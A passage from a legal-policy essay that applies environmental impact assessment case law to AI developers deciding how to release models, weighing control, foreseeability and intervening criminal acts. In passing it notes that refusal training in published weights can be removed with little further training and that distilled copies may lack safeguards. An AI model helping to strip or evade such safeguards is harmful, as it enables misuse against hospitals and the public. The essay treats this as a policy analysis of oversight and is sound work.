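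A year earlier, in three cases about export terminals, the same court had excused FERC from studying the climate effects of gas exports. FERC could have refused to license work on the terminals, which would have prevented the exports. But the Department of Energy had delegated only narrow authority to FERC and kept the decision about exports for itself, so FERC could not lawfully refuse a licence because of the exports. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the scope of a study depends on the reasons for which an agency may act, not on which activities it regulates.

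Kavanaugh gives the Board's lack of authority over wells and refineries as an additional reason for leaving them out, and writes as though an agency has to study another project only if it regulates that project. By that standard, FERC could have ignored the power plants, and an AI developer could ignore what hospitals, employers and criminals do with its model, since it regulates none of them. Under Sotomayor's version, the relevant fact is that the developer may decline to release a model because of what those people would do with it.

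It is uncertain how much of *Sabal Trail* remains good law. Kavanaugh mentions it as a precedent the appeals court had relied on, but does not declare it overruled. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition*, an analysis by Columbia Law School's climate law centre, reads the majority narrowly and argues that agencies with broad powers, such as those that decide whether to allow drilling on public land, may still have to consider emissions from burning the fuel. That is plausible for those agencies, but *Sabal Trail* itself would probably be decided differently now, because the power plants are a long way from most of the pipeline, other authorities license them, and a court would have to defer if FERC reasonably called them separate projects. Agencies can still leave out effects they have no power to act on, and may no longer be obliged to study even those they can act on.

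### What a developer can do at each stage

A developer has more freedom to refuse customers than a common carrier does. Before training, it can decide not to build the model, or leave dangerous material out of the training data. After training, it can test the model, keep it for its own staff, or offer it only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. It may do any of this because of what third parties would otherwise do, which is the reason the Board could not act on.

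If the developer releases the model on its own servers, it keeps much of its power to prevent harm. It can forbid certain uses in its terms, filter requests, close accounts, and look for suspicious patterns that show up only across many accounts. When it finds a fault, it can change the model for every user at once or take it down.

None of this gives the developer complete control. A criminal whose account is closed can open another, or break an attack into requests that each look innocent. A developer may also have promised its business customers not to keep their records, so it cannot review them later. But the developer chose to make that promise, and no statute required it.

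A developer gives up most of these powers at once when it publishes the weights. Releasing a corrected version does not change the copies people have already downloaded. The model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests remains in the published weights, but anyone can remove much of it with a small amount of further training. The developer can still warn people and decide what to do with its next model.

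When another firm copies a model by training on its outputs, the developer loses control gradually, without having agreed to it and perhaps without noticing. While the firm is still collecting answers, the developer can look for unusually large or systematic sets of questions, limit how many answers one customer may buy, and suspend accounts. It can also withhold the model's intermediate reasoning, which is valuable training material. Once the firm has enough answers, none of these measures affects the copy.

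### Does the test reward giving up control?

Publishing a model's weights could already shrink its assessment under the *Seven County* rule, and the main objection to a control test is that it would make this problem worse. The Clean Air Act regulations also at issue in *Public Citizen* already contain a test that would reward giving up control. They require agencies to check certain emissions, but the agency had to count later, indirect emissions only if it could "practicably control" them and would keep that control as part of a continuing programme.

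Suppose a legislature copied that wording into an AI law, and two companies had equally capable models. One company runs its model on its own servers and monitors for misuse, so it has continuing control and must study misuse. The other publishes its model's weights and keeps no continuing control, so it would not have to study misuse, even though publishing the weights made misuse harder to correct.

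The natural reply is to judge control just before release. Both companies have the same power then, because either can still withhold its model. The company that publishes its weights gives up that power, whereas the lorry agency never had the power to refuse. Similarly, a driver who releases the handbrake at the top of a hill is not excused because he had no control over the car by the time it reached the bottom.

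This reply seems right, and it also fits the purpose of an assessment. A company needs the assessment more if it publishes its model's weights, because it has only one chance to use the findings. If it hosted the model instead, it could later correct some of what it failed to predict.

But if control is judged before release, the developer can prevent every later effect of its model by not releasing it. The control test then excludes almost nothing, and we are nearly back to but-for cause, with the carpenter and his daughter. Sotomayor can avoid this because she also allows agencies to leave out remote effects. An assessor's inability to prevent an effect is a good reason to exclude it, but a different test is needed to decide where to stop among the effects it could have prevented.

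Comparing realistic options narrows the problem somewhat. A developer might be choosing between hosting the model for everyone, hosting it for a few vetted customers, publishing the weights, and holding it back. It should study an effect, such as a high chance of attacks on hospitals, if the finding could reasonably change that choice or the accompanying safeguards. This test excludes effects such as the birth of one carpenter's daughter. The regulator should have a say in the list of options, since a developer that has already announced a launch date may not consider holding the model back realistic.

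None of this would make the developer pay for every harm it could have prevented by holding the model back.

### Whose power counts

Under NEPA, the agency responsible for the study also makes the decision, so there is only one set of powers to consider. Under an AI law, the developer will typically write the assessment and decide whether to release the model, while a regulator, whose powers may be very different, reads the assessment.

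If the regulator's power determined the scope of an assessment, a weak regulator would receive a narrow one. A regulator that could demand an assessment but could not block or restrict a release would have no decision for it to inform, so under the reasoning of *Public Citizen*, the assessment would be nearly empty. The developer's power is a better starting point, because the developer decides what happens to the model. But a scope based only on the developer's power would leave out problems that only a public authority can address.

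A sensible rule would cover an effect if either the developer or the authority receiving the assessment could act on the finding. It could go slightly further and cover effects that businesses building on the model could address by changing their own products. Extending it to everyone who might find the information useful would remove the limit, because a national legislature can act on practically anything.

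Someone also has to determine what powers the developer has. Oberman and the rest of the Board disagreed about a statute that anyone could read. A developer, however, will be describing its own software and contracts, and it has an interest in understating its powers. The regulator should therefore count the controls that a developer could keep at reasonable cost, whether or not it has chosen to keep them.

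### Dividing the work along the supply chain

No single company controls everything that happens to a model. The developer can change how the model behaves in thousands of products, but only the employer in case B can decide whether a person checks the rejections. It makes sense for each to study what it can change, provided the developer passes on what the employer needs to know.

The European Union's AI Act divides duties in roughly this way among the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of a system built on it, and the deployer who uses that system. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that model providers must tell companies building on their models about the models' capabilities, limitations and training data. Providers of free, open-source models can be exempt, but not if their models pose "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. A frontier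 developer therefore cannot avoid this duty by publishing its weights.

Under the EU AI Act, a system provider's duties depend on the system's intended purpose. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update, the provider sets that purpose through its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Under draft guidance from May 2026, a system sold as broadly applicable would also count as intended for high-risk uses unless the provider excludes them. The Act can also pass duties to deployers. The obligations for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, will apply only from 2 December 2027. The weakness of this arrangement is that a provider can exclude a use on paper without doing anything to prevent it.

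Under the European Commission's (2025) July guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. If the original took 6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, for example, the modification would have to use more than 2 × 10²⁵. A modifier that cannot find out or estimate the original figure instead uses a third of a fixed threshold, which is currently 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk.

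The one-third figure comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which the Commission describes as non-binding, noting that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Still, the Commission intends to base its enforcement on the guidelines, and according to them, its powers to enforce these duties, including by fines, began on 2 August 2026. When it wrote the guidelines, the Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold, and it left itself room to change its approach.

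The compute used to modify a model is a crude measure of who is in control. Removing a model's refusals takes far less than a third of the original training compute, yet it may change the danger more than extensive extra training in Portuguese would. The guidelines still divide duties better than this suggests. The European Commission reasons that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change a model's systemic risk, so the modifier should assess it. This implies the original developer can be expected to foresee the effects of smaller changes, including those that remove safeguards with little compute. A developer about to publish weights should therefore test how the model behaves without its safeguards.

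Under the guidelines, control over the weights is also a factor in deciding who modified a model. If a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API, the developer may count as the modifier because it still holds the weights, even though the customer supplied the examples. This is sensible, since the developer could inspect the examples and refuse the job.

### The five cases under a control test

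The developer in case A controls both the model and the chatbot. It can correct the answer about the medicines, add a warning, or stop the chatbot from answering such questions, so it clearly has to study wrong medical advice.

In case B, a divided duty makes it easier to trace where the hiring screen's bias came from. The developer can test the original model for age bias and give the employer the method and results. The employer can then repeat the test on its own version and compare, so each studies the part it can change. The employer's fine-tuning would fall far below the Commission's one-third threshold, so the employer would not become a model provider, but it could still stop using the screen.

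This test gives a very different result in Case C than proximate cause did. A developer that hosts its model can refuse the criminal's requests and close the account, which is far more than the Board could do about a barrel of oil. A developer that publishes the weights loses those powers, but it had them when it decided to publish, so the hospital attack still belongs in the assessment.

The developer in case D can make copying slower and more expensive, so it should study how easily another firm could copy the model and which safeguards the copy would lack. It can learn something about the second question by testing its own model with the safeguards removed. The copying firm can add safeguards to the copy or choose not to release it, so it should have its own duty to assess the copy. This duty would help little if the firm operates where it doesn't apply.

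Case E is as difficult here as it was under the but-for test. No single developer can prevent the fall in entry-level hiring, so a test based on the developer's power would leave it out. A labour ministry might be able to act on it, for instance by subsidising training places. But a regulator responsible only for AI safety probably could not, and if that regulator receives the assessment, even the wider version of the test would leave out the fall in hiring.

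## Reasonable foreseeability: oil, steel and general-purpose models

Just before release, a developer can prevent every later effect of its model, so an assessor cannot use control to decide where to stop. A foreseeability test sets the limit by what the assessor can know. An effect is reasonably foreseeable if it is likely enough, and knowable enough in advance, that a careful assessor would take it into account. Many countries use some version of this test, although since *Seven County* an American agency may ignore a foreseeable effect that comes from a separate project.

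The reasonable foreseeability test combines three questions: whether the assessor can foresee the kind of effect, whether she can estimate its size, and how likely it must be before she has to report it. The answers can differ. An engineer planning a mountain road knows that drivers will crash on it, and can estimate how many from the record of similar roads. She also knows that a rockfall could one day bury a bus, but she may have no way to quantify that risk. Knowing about ordinary crashes doesn't help her decide whether to include the rockfall in her report.

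### Six wells in Surrey

The UK Supreme Court gave these questions their fullest recent treatment in *R (Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024). A company wanted to expand an oil site at Horse Hill and produce oil from six wells over 20 years. British regulations, which implement a European Union directive on environmental impact assessment, required a study of the project's likely significant effects, "direct and indirect", including those on the climate.

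Surrey County Council at first told the company that its study should consider the global warming potential of the oil, but later accepted a study that covered only the gases released within the site boundary. The council gave permission in 2019. Sarah Finch, a local resident, challenged the decision and lost in the High Court and the Court of Appeal, but the Supreme Court ruled for her by three votes to two.

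Both sides agreed that if the company extracted the oil, others would inevitably refine and burn it, and that anyone could estimate the resulting emissions. In a witness statement, a council officer multiplied the expected output of 3.3 million tonnes of oil by a published conversion factor of 3.22 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of oil, which gave 10.6 million tonnes. The company's own study had reported 140,958 tonnes from the site and called the effect on the climate "negligible", but it had left out the emissions from burning the oil, which were about 75 times as large.

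### Why the majority counted the smoke

Lord Leggatt, writing for the majority, treated the meaning of "effects of the project" as a question of causation. He considered the but-for test too weak, but the link in this case was far stronger. Extracting the oil was necessary for the emissions and, on the agreed facts, also sufficient, since it guaranteed them. He therefore did not need to decide how much weaker a link could be and still count.

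Leggatt then considered the council's reasons for leaving the emissions out. The company had argued that the emissions were beyond its control. He replied that they were entirely within its control, because if it extracted no oil there would be no emissions.

The company had also argued that the oil had to pass through a refinery before anyone could burn it, and that the refinery would need its own assessment. Leggatt answered that refining does not change what oil is or what people intend to do with it, and that one effect can have several causes, so the emissions from burning the oil could belong in both assessments. Eleven months later, Kavanaugh treated the refineries at the end of the Utah railway as a reason not to require assessment of downstream effects.

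The majority also disagreed with *Public Citizen* about what an assessment is for. Leggatt wrote that even if national policy had required the council to approve the wells, the council would still have had to assess their effect on the climate, so that it and the public understood the consequences. On that view, an assessor may not leave out an effect merely because knowing about it would not change the decision.

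All five judges, including the two dissenters, rejected the Court of Appeal's idea that each planning authority could decide for itself whether the emissions were close enough to the project to count. Leggatt objected that nobody had said how many intermediate steps were too many, or why the number should matter. Under that approach, two councils could have treated identical wells in opposite ways and both been right. An AI law that lets each developer choose its own stopping point would have the same defect.

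Leggatt's own limit on what an assessment must cover is the available evidence. The directive covers "likely" effects, and he noted that the UN's climate panel uses that word for probabilities of 66 per cent or more. He thought this threshold arguably too strict but left the matter open. He decided that "conjecture and speculation have no place" in an assessment. If an assessor has too little evidence to judge whether an effect is likely, she need not identify or describe it. He correctly observed that being unable to judge whether an effect is likely differs from believing it unlikely, but under his rule the reader of the assessment never hears of the effect in either case.

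### Lord Sales's dissent

Lord Sales, with whom Lord Richards agreed, thought that the majority had asked local officials to do something pointless. In his view the directive exists to help an authority make a practical decision, for instance by changing a project's design or attaching conditions to its permit. A county council cannot change how the world uses petrol, so it could act on the figure of 10.6 million tonnes only by refusing permission because the figure was too large. That would put it in conflict with the national government, which sets the country's carbon budgets and decides how quickly each industry must change.

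He also argued from proportionality, the EU law principle that a measure may not impose burdens beyond what its purpose requires. Companies would have to collect information about distant emissions, and councils would have to assess it, although neither could use it. The refinery's assessment might cover the same emissions again, and the two authorities might disagree, with no procedure for resolving it. He also noted that the directive has no method for estimating downstream emissions, which he would have expected if its drafters had wanted everyone to estimate them.

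The argument about burden is weak on the facts, because the estimate took one multiplication. The argument about who should decide is much stronger, at least for a council. It has less force for AI, where the reader of an assessment would probably be a national regulator and the developer can redesign its product in ways an oil company can't. It still has some force, because an AI safety regulator could do as little with a forecast about entry-level hiring as Surrey County Council could with its climate figure. Lord Sales would leave the forecast out, but it would be better to send it to a ministry that can act on it.

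### Oil and steel

The High Court judge, Holgate, had worried that this reasoning had no clear limit. If burning petrol is an effect of extracting oil, then driving a car might be an effect of making the metal in it, and flying might be an effect of making an aircraft part. Every factory's impact assessment would then have to cover the use of whatever its products went into.

Leggatt answered that oil is unusual. Nearly everyone who buys it burns it, so an assessor doesn't need to know anything about the buyers. Steel goes into many kinds of product, which people use for many purposes. The effects of those products depend on "innumerable decisions" by other people, so making the steel is far from sufficient to cause them, and an assessor couldn't meaningfully estimate them at the time of approval. A small aircraft part may also contribute too little to the whole aircraft to justify attributing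 the flight to the factory that made the part.

This contrast is sensible but weaker than it looks, because steelmakers have order books. A mill with a 20-year contract to supply one car factory would know roughly how many cars its steel was going into, and an assessor could find out how far the average car travels. The steel would be the same as before, but the assessor would know more about its use. Foreseeability therefore depends on whether anyone has evidence about a particular use, and a single material can have some uses that meet this test and others that don't.

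*Finch* does not settle most of the cases between these examples. Kimblin points out in *The Downstream Effects of Finch* that the majority described several tests of causation and did not choose among them, because inevitable combustion satisfied them all. The judgment's effect is uncertain in cases where the downstream use is merely probable, which are the ones that resemble AI.

### From North Sea gas to chicken manure

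Other courts have readily followed *Finch* on fossil fuels. In *The Norwegian State v Greenpeace Nordic, Nature and Youth Norway* (2025), the EFTA Court, which interprets European economic law for Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, advised that emissions from oil and gas sold to third parties are effects of the project that extracts them. Yggdrasil, one of the disputed developments, would lead to an estimated 365 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The court cited an older European ruling on doubling a railway track, which counted the noise from the extra trains the track would allow rather than from the building work. That precedent would have worked against the counties in Utah.

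The European Court of Human Rights has required states to carry out a comprehensive assessment as part of their duty to protect people from climate change. However, in *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway* (2025), it accepted that Norway could leave the assessment until a later stage of licensing.

The British government paused its assessments of offshore oil and gas projects after *Finch* and issued new guidance in June 2025. *The Latest on Scope 3 Emissions* (Tromans, David and Keating, 2025) describes how the guidance handles uncertainty about what buyers will do. The assessor starts by presuming that they will burn everything the field produces. A company may present evidence that some of the oil will become plastic instead, but it must still show the full-combustion figure alongside its own. It must also use a high estimate of production. This is a good approach because the party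 that knows most about the product has to supply the evidence for a smaller number.

The wider scope has not automatically blocked projects. Slaughter and May's *Climate litigation* reports that, after *Finch*, everyone involved in challenges to two North Sea fields, Jackdaw and Rosebank, agreed that the existing permits were unlawful. The companies submitted new assessments that included combustion emissions. The energy secretary agreed to consent for Jackdaw on 19 October 2026, according to Hilson's *Waiting or Pushing?* (2026). Rosebank was still awaiting a decision in early December.

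*Finch* also did not establish how much weight decision-makers should give an effect once they have counted it. In a 2025 case about a gas-fired power station on Teesside, the Court of Appeal held that the minister could judge the significance of about 20 million tonnes of emissions for herself, without comparing them to any particular benchmark. The court distinguished that judgement from the question in *Finch*, which was whether emissions belonged in the assessment.

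The most useful case for AI concerns a farm in Shropshire that wanted to house 200,000 chickens, which would produce 3,600 tonnes of manure a year. The manure would go to a plant that turns it into gas and a residue called digestate, which farmers would spread on their land. The harm to rivers would depend on which land they used, how much they spread, and what was already in the soil. The council's assessment ignored digestate, and in 2025 the High Court held that this was unlawful. The judge, Fordham, accepted that the harm was contingent but did not think this was a reason to ignore it, because the harm from raw manure is contingent too.

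Tromans and colleagues criticise Fordham for seeming to let a council decide whether digestate is an effect of the farm, when under *Finch* the council may judge only whether the effect is likely. They are probably right about the law. The result of the case still extends *Finch* well beyond oil, because a process changes the manure into digestate, and its effects then depend on the decisions of unidentified farmers.

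A planning officer in Norfolk reached a similar view about a proposal for 14,000 pigs and 714,000 chickens. People disagreed about whether the assessor could quantify all the emissions from the animals' feed and other sources. The officer advised that at least some of them were plainly quantifiable and that the applicant had not assessed them, and the committee refused permission. People arguing about general-purpose models can easily forget that an assessor who can't estimate every effect should still estimate the ones they can.

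### When only the size is unknown

The US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit had already dealt with effects that an assessor can predict in kind but not in amount. *Mid States Coalition for Progress v. Surface Transportation Board* (2003) concerned a plan to build about 280 miles of new railway to the coal mines of Wyoming's Powder River Basin. The line would make low-sulphur coal cheaper to deliver, and opponents argued that power stations would burn more of it. The Board, which later approved the railway in Utah, replied that nobody could say how much more.

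The court held that when an assessor can foresee the nature of an effect but not its extent, "the agency may not simply ignore the effect". It also pointed out that economists had computer models for forecasting coal use. The Board then ran such a model, found only a small increase in emissions and approved the railway again, which was a respectable outcome for an assessment even though the opponents had wanted a different one. In 2006 the same court accepted that study.

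*Mid States* and *Finch* lead to different results for steel. The kind of effect is foreseeable, since some of the steel will go into cars and people will drive them, but the amount is hard to estimate. Under *Finch* the assessor may leave the cars out if she can't make a meaningful estimate, while under *Mid States* she has to say what she can. After *Seven County*, *Mid States* may no longer bind anyone in a case like its own, but its reasoning about ignorance is still the better model for an AI law. A steelworks gains little by remaining ignorant of what motorists do, but a developer decides which tests to run on its model. If missing evidence excused the developer from mentioning an effect, it could shorten its assessment by running fewer tests.

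### Catastrophes that will probably not happen

The likelihood question is hardest when the harm would be enormous. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills a million people is, on average, as bad as a thousand certain deaths. An assessor who studied only effects with a probability above 66 per cent, or even above 50, would leave that accident out.

American regulators tried two answers. The first came in 1978, when the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversaw NEPA, began requiring a "worst case analysis" when an agency lacked important information about a serious harm and couldn't get it at reasonable cost. The agency had to describe the worst outcome and indicate how likely it was. In 1983 a federal appeals court applied the rule to a proposed oil terminal in Galveston Bay, Texas, and required the Army Corps of Engineers to consider a supertanker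 losing its entire cargo.

An opponent can always think of a worse case than the one an agency has analysed. In 1986 the Council replaced the rule. An agency still had to obtain missing information if it was essential to choosing among the alternatives and the cost was not exorbitant. Otherwise, the agency had to say in its statement that the information was missing, explain why it mattered, summarise the existing credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the harm by generally accepted scientific methods. The new rule expressly covered low-probability catastrophes, provided that the analysis was supported by "credible scientific evidence" and did not rest on pure conjecture.

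*Methow Valley*, the ski resort case, tested the change. The appeals court had told the Forest Service to analyse the worst case if it couldn't predict the resort's effect on the mule deer. The Supreme Court disagreed in 1989, holding that NEPA itself had never required worst-case analysis and that the Council had good reason to stop highly speculative harms from distorting decisions.

The 1986 standard applied across the government for almost forty years, until the Council withdrew all its NEPA regulations in 2025. Each agency now uses its own procedures. The statute still refers to "reasonably foreseeable" effects, but it doesn't contain the Council's explanation that these can include improbable catastrophes.

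An AI law would be better if its text included that explanation. The 1986 standard requires evidence of how a disaster could happen, but not evidence that it probably will. Suppose a developer's tests show that its model can guide a beginner through several of the difficult steps in making a dangerous virus. The probability that someone will finish the work and release the virus is unknown and may be very small, but the tests are still credible evidence of how it could happen, so the assessment should describe the danger and state which steps remain untested. A scenario in which a model brings down a government by some unspecified means would not qualify until somebody could show how at least part of it might work.

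This standard will miss disasters that nobody has thought to test for. Worst-case analysis might catch a few of them, but it would list them among hundreds of invented scenarios, and a regulator couldn't tell which to take seriously.

### The dentist's problem

Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, thinks impact assessments don't work for general-purpose models. His argument, in Hyperdimensional's *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*, concerns state laws and bills against algorithmic discrimination that require businesses to assess an AI system before using it for important decisions. He concedes that the requirement is plausible for a bank that trains a simple program to predict who will repay a loan. The program does one thing, the bank's old records may well reflect past discrimination, and pausing to check them does little harm.

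Ball then imagines a dentist who asks a powerful chatbot to help with invoices. Within a minute it has written software for the paperwork, proposed a new way to run the office and built a model for setting prices. Any of this might affect some group of patients more than others, so the dentist has to write an assessment. The assessment must state the system's purpose and intended uses, but the dentist can learn these only by using the system, which the law forbids until the assessment is finished. Ball expects businesses to respond by centralising their decisions about AI, discouraging experiments and watching their staff. He would exempt all such models from these laws.

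This is a persuasive objection to burdening dentists, but it doesn't show that nobody can foresee how people will use a general-purpose model. The dentist sees one practice, whereas the developer may see what happens in thousands over a year. Similarly, an insurer can predict roughly how many houses will burn down without knowing which ones. Ball's exemption would remove the duty from the only party that has figures on overall use.

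Developers have begun to publish such figures. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues at OpenAI and Harvard drew a random sample of about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. Software sorted the messages by topic, so no researcher had to read them. Requests for practical guidance, information and help with writing made up more than three-quarters of use. Tutoring and teaching accounted for about 10 per cent of messages, health, fitness, beauty and self-care for 5.7 per cent, and computer programming for 4.2 per cent. By the end of the period, more than 70 per cent of messages were unrelated to paid work.

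Anthropic has published similar studies of its model Claude. For the first, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), Handa, Tamkin and colleagues used software to match more than four million conversations to the US government's catalogue of work tasks. About 37 per cent of the conversations matched tasks in computing and mathematical occupations. For a January 2026 report, Anthropic analysed about a million conversations from November 2025 and found more than 3,000 different work tasks, but the ten most common made up 24 per cent of the sample. Claude's uses are numerous, as Ball would expect, but also quite concentrated.

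The shares depend heavily on who supplies the model and to whom. In *State of AI* (2025), Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues studied more than 100 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from OpenRouter, a service that connects software to models from many companies. They report that programming grew from about 11 per cent of use to more than half within a year, and that role-play and storytelling made up about half the use of models with published weights. A developer that used ChatGPT's figures in its own assessment could be badly wrong about how people use its model.

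These studies have gaps that matter for an assessment. The ChatGPT sample leaves out business customers and users whose accounts OpenAI had banned, and the banned users are the people an assessor would want to know about in case C. Most of the data come from before people routinely gave models long tasks to do alone. The classifiers' label "writing" does not distinguish a wedding speech from a fraudulent letter. Developers get usage figures only after release, so an assessor has to infer a new model's uses from its predecessor's, which works for things people already do but not for uses the new model makes possible.

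### Is a general-purpose model oil or steel?

A general-purpose model fits the majority's description of steel in *Finch*. It has countless uses, which depend on countless decisions by other people, and it often forms one part of a larger product. A developer's lawyer could reuse Leggatt's paragraph about the steel factory with very few changes.

But steel was a special case because there was no evidence of how it would be used, and the usage studies provide that evidence for general-purpose models. When hundreds of millions of people use a model, some uses are as certain as the burning of oil. Someone will ask it about medicines today, for example, even though we can't be certain that any particular user will. The materiality point also fails for many products, because the model makes up most of a chatbot or a hiring screen, whereas a rivet is a small part of a wing.

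The chicken farm is a closer comparison to a general-purpose model than oil or steel. The assessor knows roughly how much manure will leave the farm, that others will process and spread it, and what kind of harm can follow. She doesn't know which fields will receive it or how much damage each will suffer. She can still estimate the nitrogen and describe what it does to a river, which makes her report useful even without a figure for the eventual damage.

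An assessor can treat a model in the same way, one effect at a time. The calculation in *Finch* needed a quantity and one conversion factor, while the one for wrong medical answers needs a quantity and about three. In July 2025 people sent ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week, so if 5.7 per cent concerned health and related topics, that makes roughly a billion. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in a thousand of these asks about combining medicines, that the model gives a dangerous answer one time in a hundred, and that one in twenty people who receive such an answer follows it and falls ill. The result would be 500 illnesses a week.

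The developer can measure the first factor by sampling messages and the second by having pharmacists grade the answers. The third is much harder to measure, because people who fall ill rarely tell the chatbot. If it could be anywhere from one in ten to one in a thousand, the estimate ranges from 1,000 illnesses a week down to 10. Even with a range this wide, a regulator can conclude that the problem is real but not an epidemic, and that a survey of hospital patients would be worth paying for. The developer can also conclude that halving the rate of dangerous answers would halve the harm, whatever the third factor is.

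Other effects can only be described. If nobody can give even a rough range for one of the factors, a number would be false precision, so the assessor should say what could happen, how, and what evidence would settle the question.

### The five cases by kind, size and likelihood

The calculation shows that Case A passes on all three questions. With so many users, some illnesses are almost certain even though any one user's illness is improbable, and an assessor has to consider the whole group.

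For the hiring screen in case B, the developer can foresee the kind of harm, because employers already use models to sort applicants and age bias is a well-known fault. It can estimate its own model's contribution by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's age. It cannot estimate what a particular employer's old records will add. Under *Finch* it might leave that part out as conjecture, while under *Mid States* it would have to warn employers that training a model on such records can make it discriminate. The warning would take one paragraph, and employers would know from it what to test.

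The case for counting the missing jobs in case E is stronger under foreseeability than under any of the earlier tests. The test is whether a careful assessor would expect the hiring decisions, regardless of whose project they are or whether one developer could prevent them. A developer that advertises its model as a substitute for junior staff has good reason to expect them. The number of missing jobs is harder to foresee. In an Irish case about a cheese factory that Leggatt discussed in *Finch*, the court was willing to count the emissions from producing the factory's 450 million litres of milk, but found a possible future increase in milk production because of the factory "entirely elusive, contingent and speculative". A forecast of how many beginners one model will keep out of work looks similarly speculative. The developer can still report which entry-level tasks its customers hand to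 the model and how fast the share of such tasks is growing, and leave the national forecast to labour economists, who have everyone's figures.

In case D, the developer can foresee that rivals will try to copy a successful model and that a copy may lack the original's safeguards. The developer can train a small copy itself to measure how many of the model's answers a rival would need. The amount of fraud that follows depends on what the copying firm does and who obtains the copy, so the assessor can only describe it, not measure it.

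In Case C, the likelihood of an attack depends on how the attack is defined. The chance that criminals will use the model against any given hospital is tiny, but the chance that they will use it against at least one hospital may be high. The developer has no good figure for either, but it can measure whether the model finds weaknesses and writes working programs to exploit them. If the model can do both, that is credible evidence of a serious harm, and the attack belongs in the assessment unless the criminal's own decision to commit it is a reason to exclude it.

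## Harm that passes through someone else's deliberate act

A developer can foresee that criminals will use its model to attack hospitals, but each attack happens only because a criminal decides to commit it. Lawyers call that decision an intervening act, a later act by someone else that comes between the assessed action and the harm. Two American appeals courts disagreed about whether such an act ends the assessor's duty, both in cases about terrorist attacks on nuclear sites.

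### Casks at Diablo Canyon

In December 2001, three months after the September 11 attacks, Pacific Gas and Electric applied for a licence to store spent nuclear fuel in up to 140 casks at its Diablo Canyon plant in California. A local group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to study how a terrorist attack on the casks would affect the environment. The Commission refused, and its environmental assessment found no significant impact.

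The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave four reasons for leaving terrorist attacks out of its environmental review of a licence. It argued that an attack was too far removed from the expected consequences of granting the licence, that any analysis would be meaningless because nobody could determine the risk, that the National Environmental Policy Act no longer required a worst-case analysis, and that a public process was the wrong place for security secrets. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), Judge Sidney Thomas rejected all four, writing for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states.

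Thomas divided the causal chain into three events: the licence, a change in the physical environment, and an effect on people. *Metropolitan Edison*, the Three Mile Island case, was about the step from the physical change to the neighbours' distress. The Diablo Canyon dispute was about the earlier step, from the licence to the physical change, and the court asked only whether an attack was so "remote and highly speculative" that the agency could ignore it. The Commission could hardly call an attack that, because it was carrying out a "top to bottom" security review against the same threat and had since 1977 required nuclear plants to plan for an attack by a force of a specified size, training and weaponry.

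The court's answer about unknown risk is the most useful for AI. An assessor does not need to know the probability of an attack to work out how attackers might carry it out, where the site is weak, and how much radiation might escape. The petitioners wanted the range of an attack's likely consequences, not the worst case. On secrecy, the Supreme Court had held in 1981 that the Navy might have to complete a review and use it in its decision even if it could never publish the results.

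The ruling left the Commission free to reach any conclusion it could support. The Commission wrote a supplementary assessment. Mothers for Peace challenged that too, and demanded a closed hearing at which the Commission would share the sensitive material. Thomas (2011), in *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC*, rejected both the challenge and the demand for a hearing. In *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016), the Ninth Circuit applied the same duty to a Navy site in downtown San Diego and found that the Navy had met it. Agencies evidently could meet the requirement, although outsiders had no way to check the most sensitive part of their assessments.

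### An aircraft over New Jersey

In 2005, the operator of the Oyster Creek nuclear plant in New Jersey applied to run it for another twenty years. The state's environmental department wanted the Commission to study an aircraft attack on the plant, and the Commission again refused. This time the Commission won in court, and Judge Jane Roth's decision in *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2009) created what Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) called a circuit split, meaning that federal law now differed between regions of the country.

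The argument runs as follows:

1. NEPA covers an effect only if it has a reasonably close causal relationship to the agency's action.
2. The line between close and remote roughly follows the limits of the agency's control.
3. The Commission controls the equipment inside a plant but has no authority over the airspace above it.
4. An attack would require at least two intervening events: a criminal's act, and a failure by all the agencies whose job is to prevent it.
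5. So the effects of an attack are too remote to require study.

Roth cited the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American liability law, which lists six factors for deciding whether a later act relieves the first actor of responsibility. She thought five of them favoured the Commission. An attack would be extraordinary, since nobody had ever attacked a nuclear plant from the air. The terrorist would be a third party acting independently and wrongfully, and would be far more to blame than the Commission. She also cited rulings that fertiliser makers were not liable for the 1993 World Trade Center and 1995 Oklahoma City bombings.

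The third premise is the weak one. The Commission cannot stop an aircraft, but it can affect how much damage the aircraft does. At Diablo Canyon, California's energy agency had asked how the risk of attack affected the spacing of the casks and the use of protective earth banks. A regulator that licenses the site can act on the answer.

The five factors also measure the wrong thing. A terrorist is more to blame than a licensing agency, but that doesn't affect whether the agency would choose a better layout after studying an attack. Roth acknowledged in a footnote that the tort rules assume a negligent first actor and that NEPA does not, but she applied the rules anyway.

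Her second ground was much better. The Commission had already concluded, in a study covering all nuclear plants, that sabotage would release no more radiation than a severe internal accident, and New Jersey had offered no contrary evidence. If two causes lead to the same release, officials can learn most of what they need to know about one by studying the other.

The Ninth Circuit's view of causation is more persuasive, partly because *Metropolitan Edison* called the effects of an actual accident "an entirely different case" from the fear of one. American courts may still prefer the Third Circuit's approach after *Seven County*, which treats third parties' decisions as one sign that a project is separate. A legislature writing an AI law does not have to follow either circuit.

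### From a target to a tool

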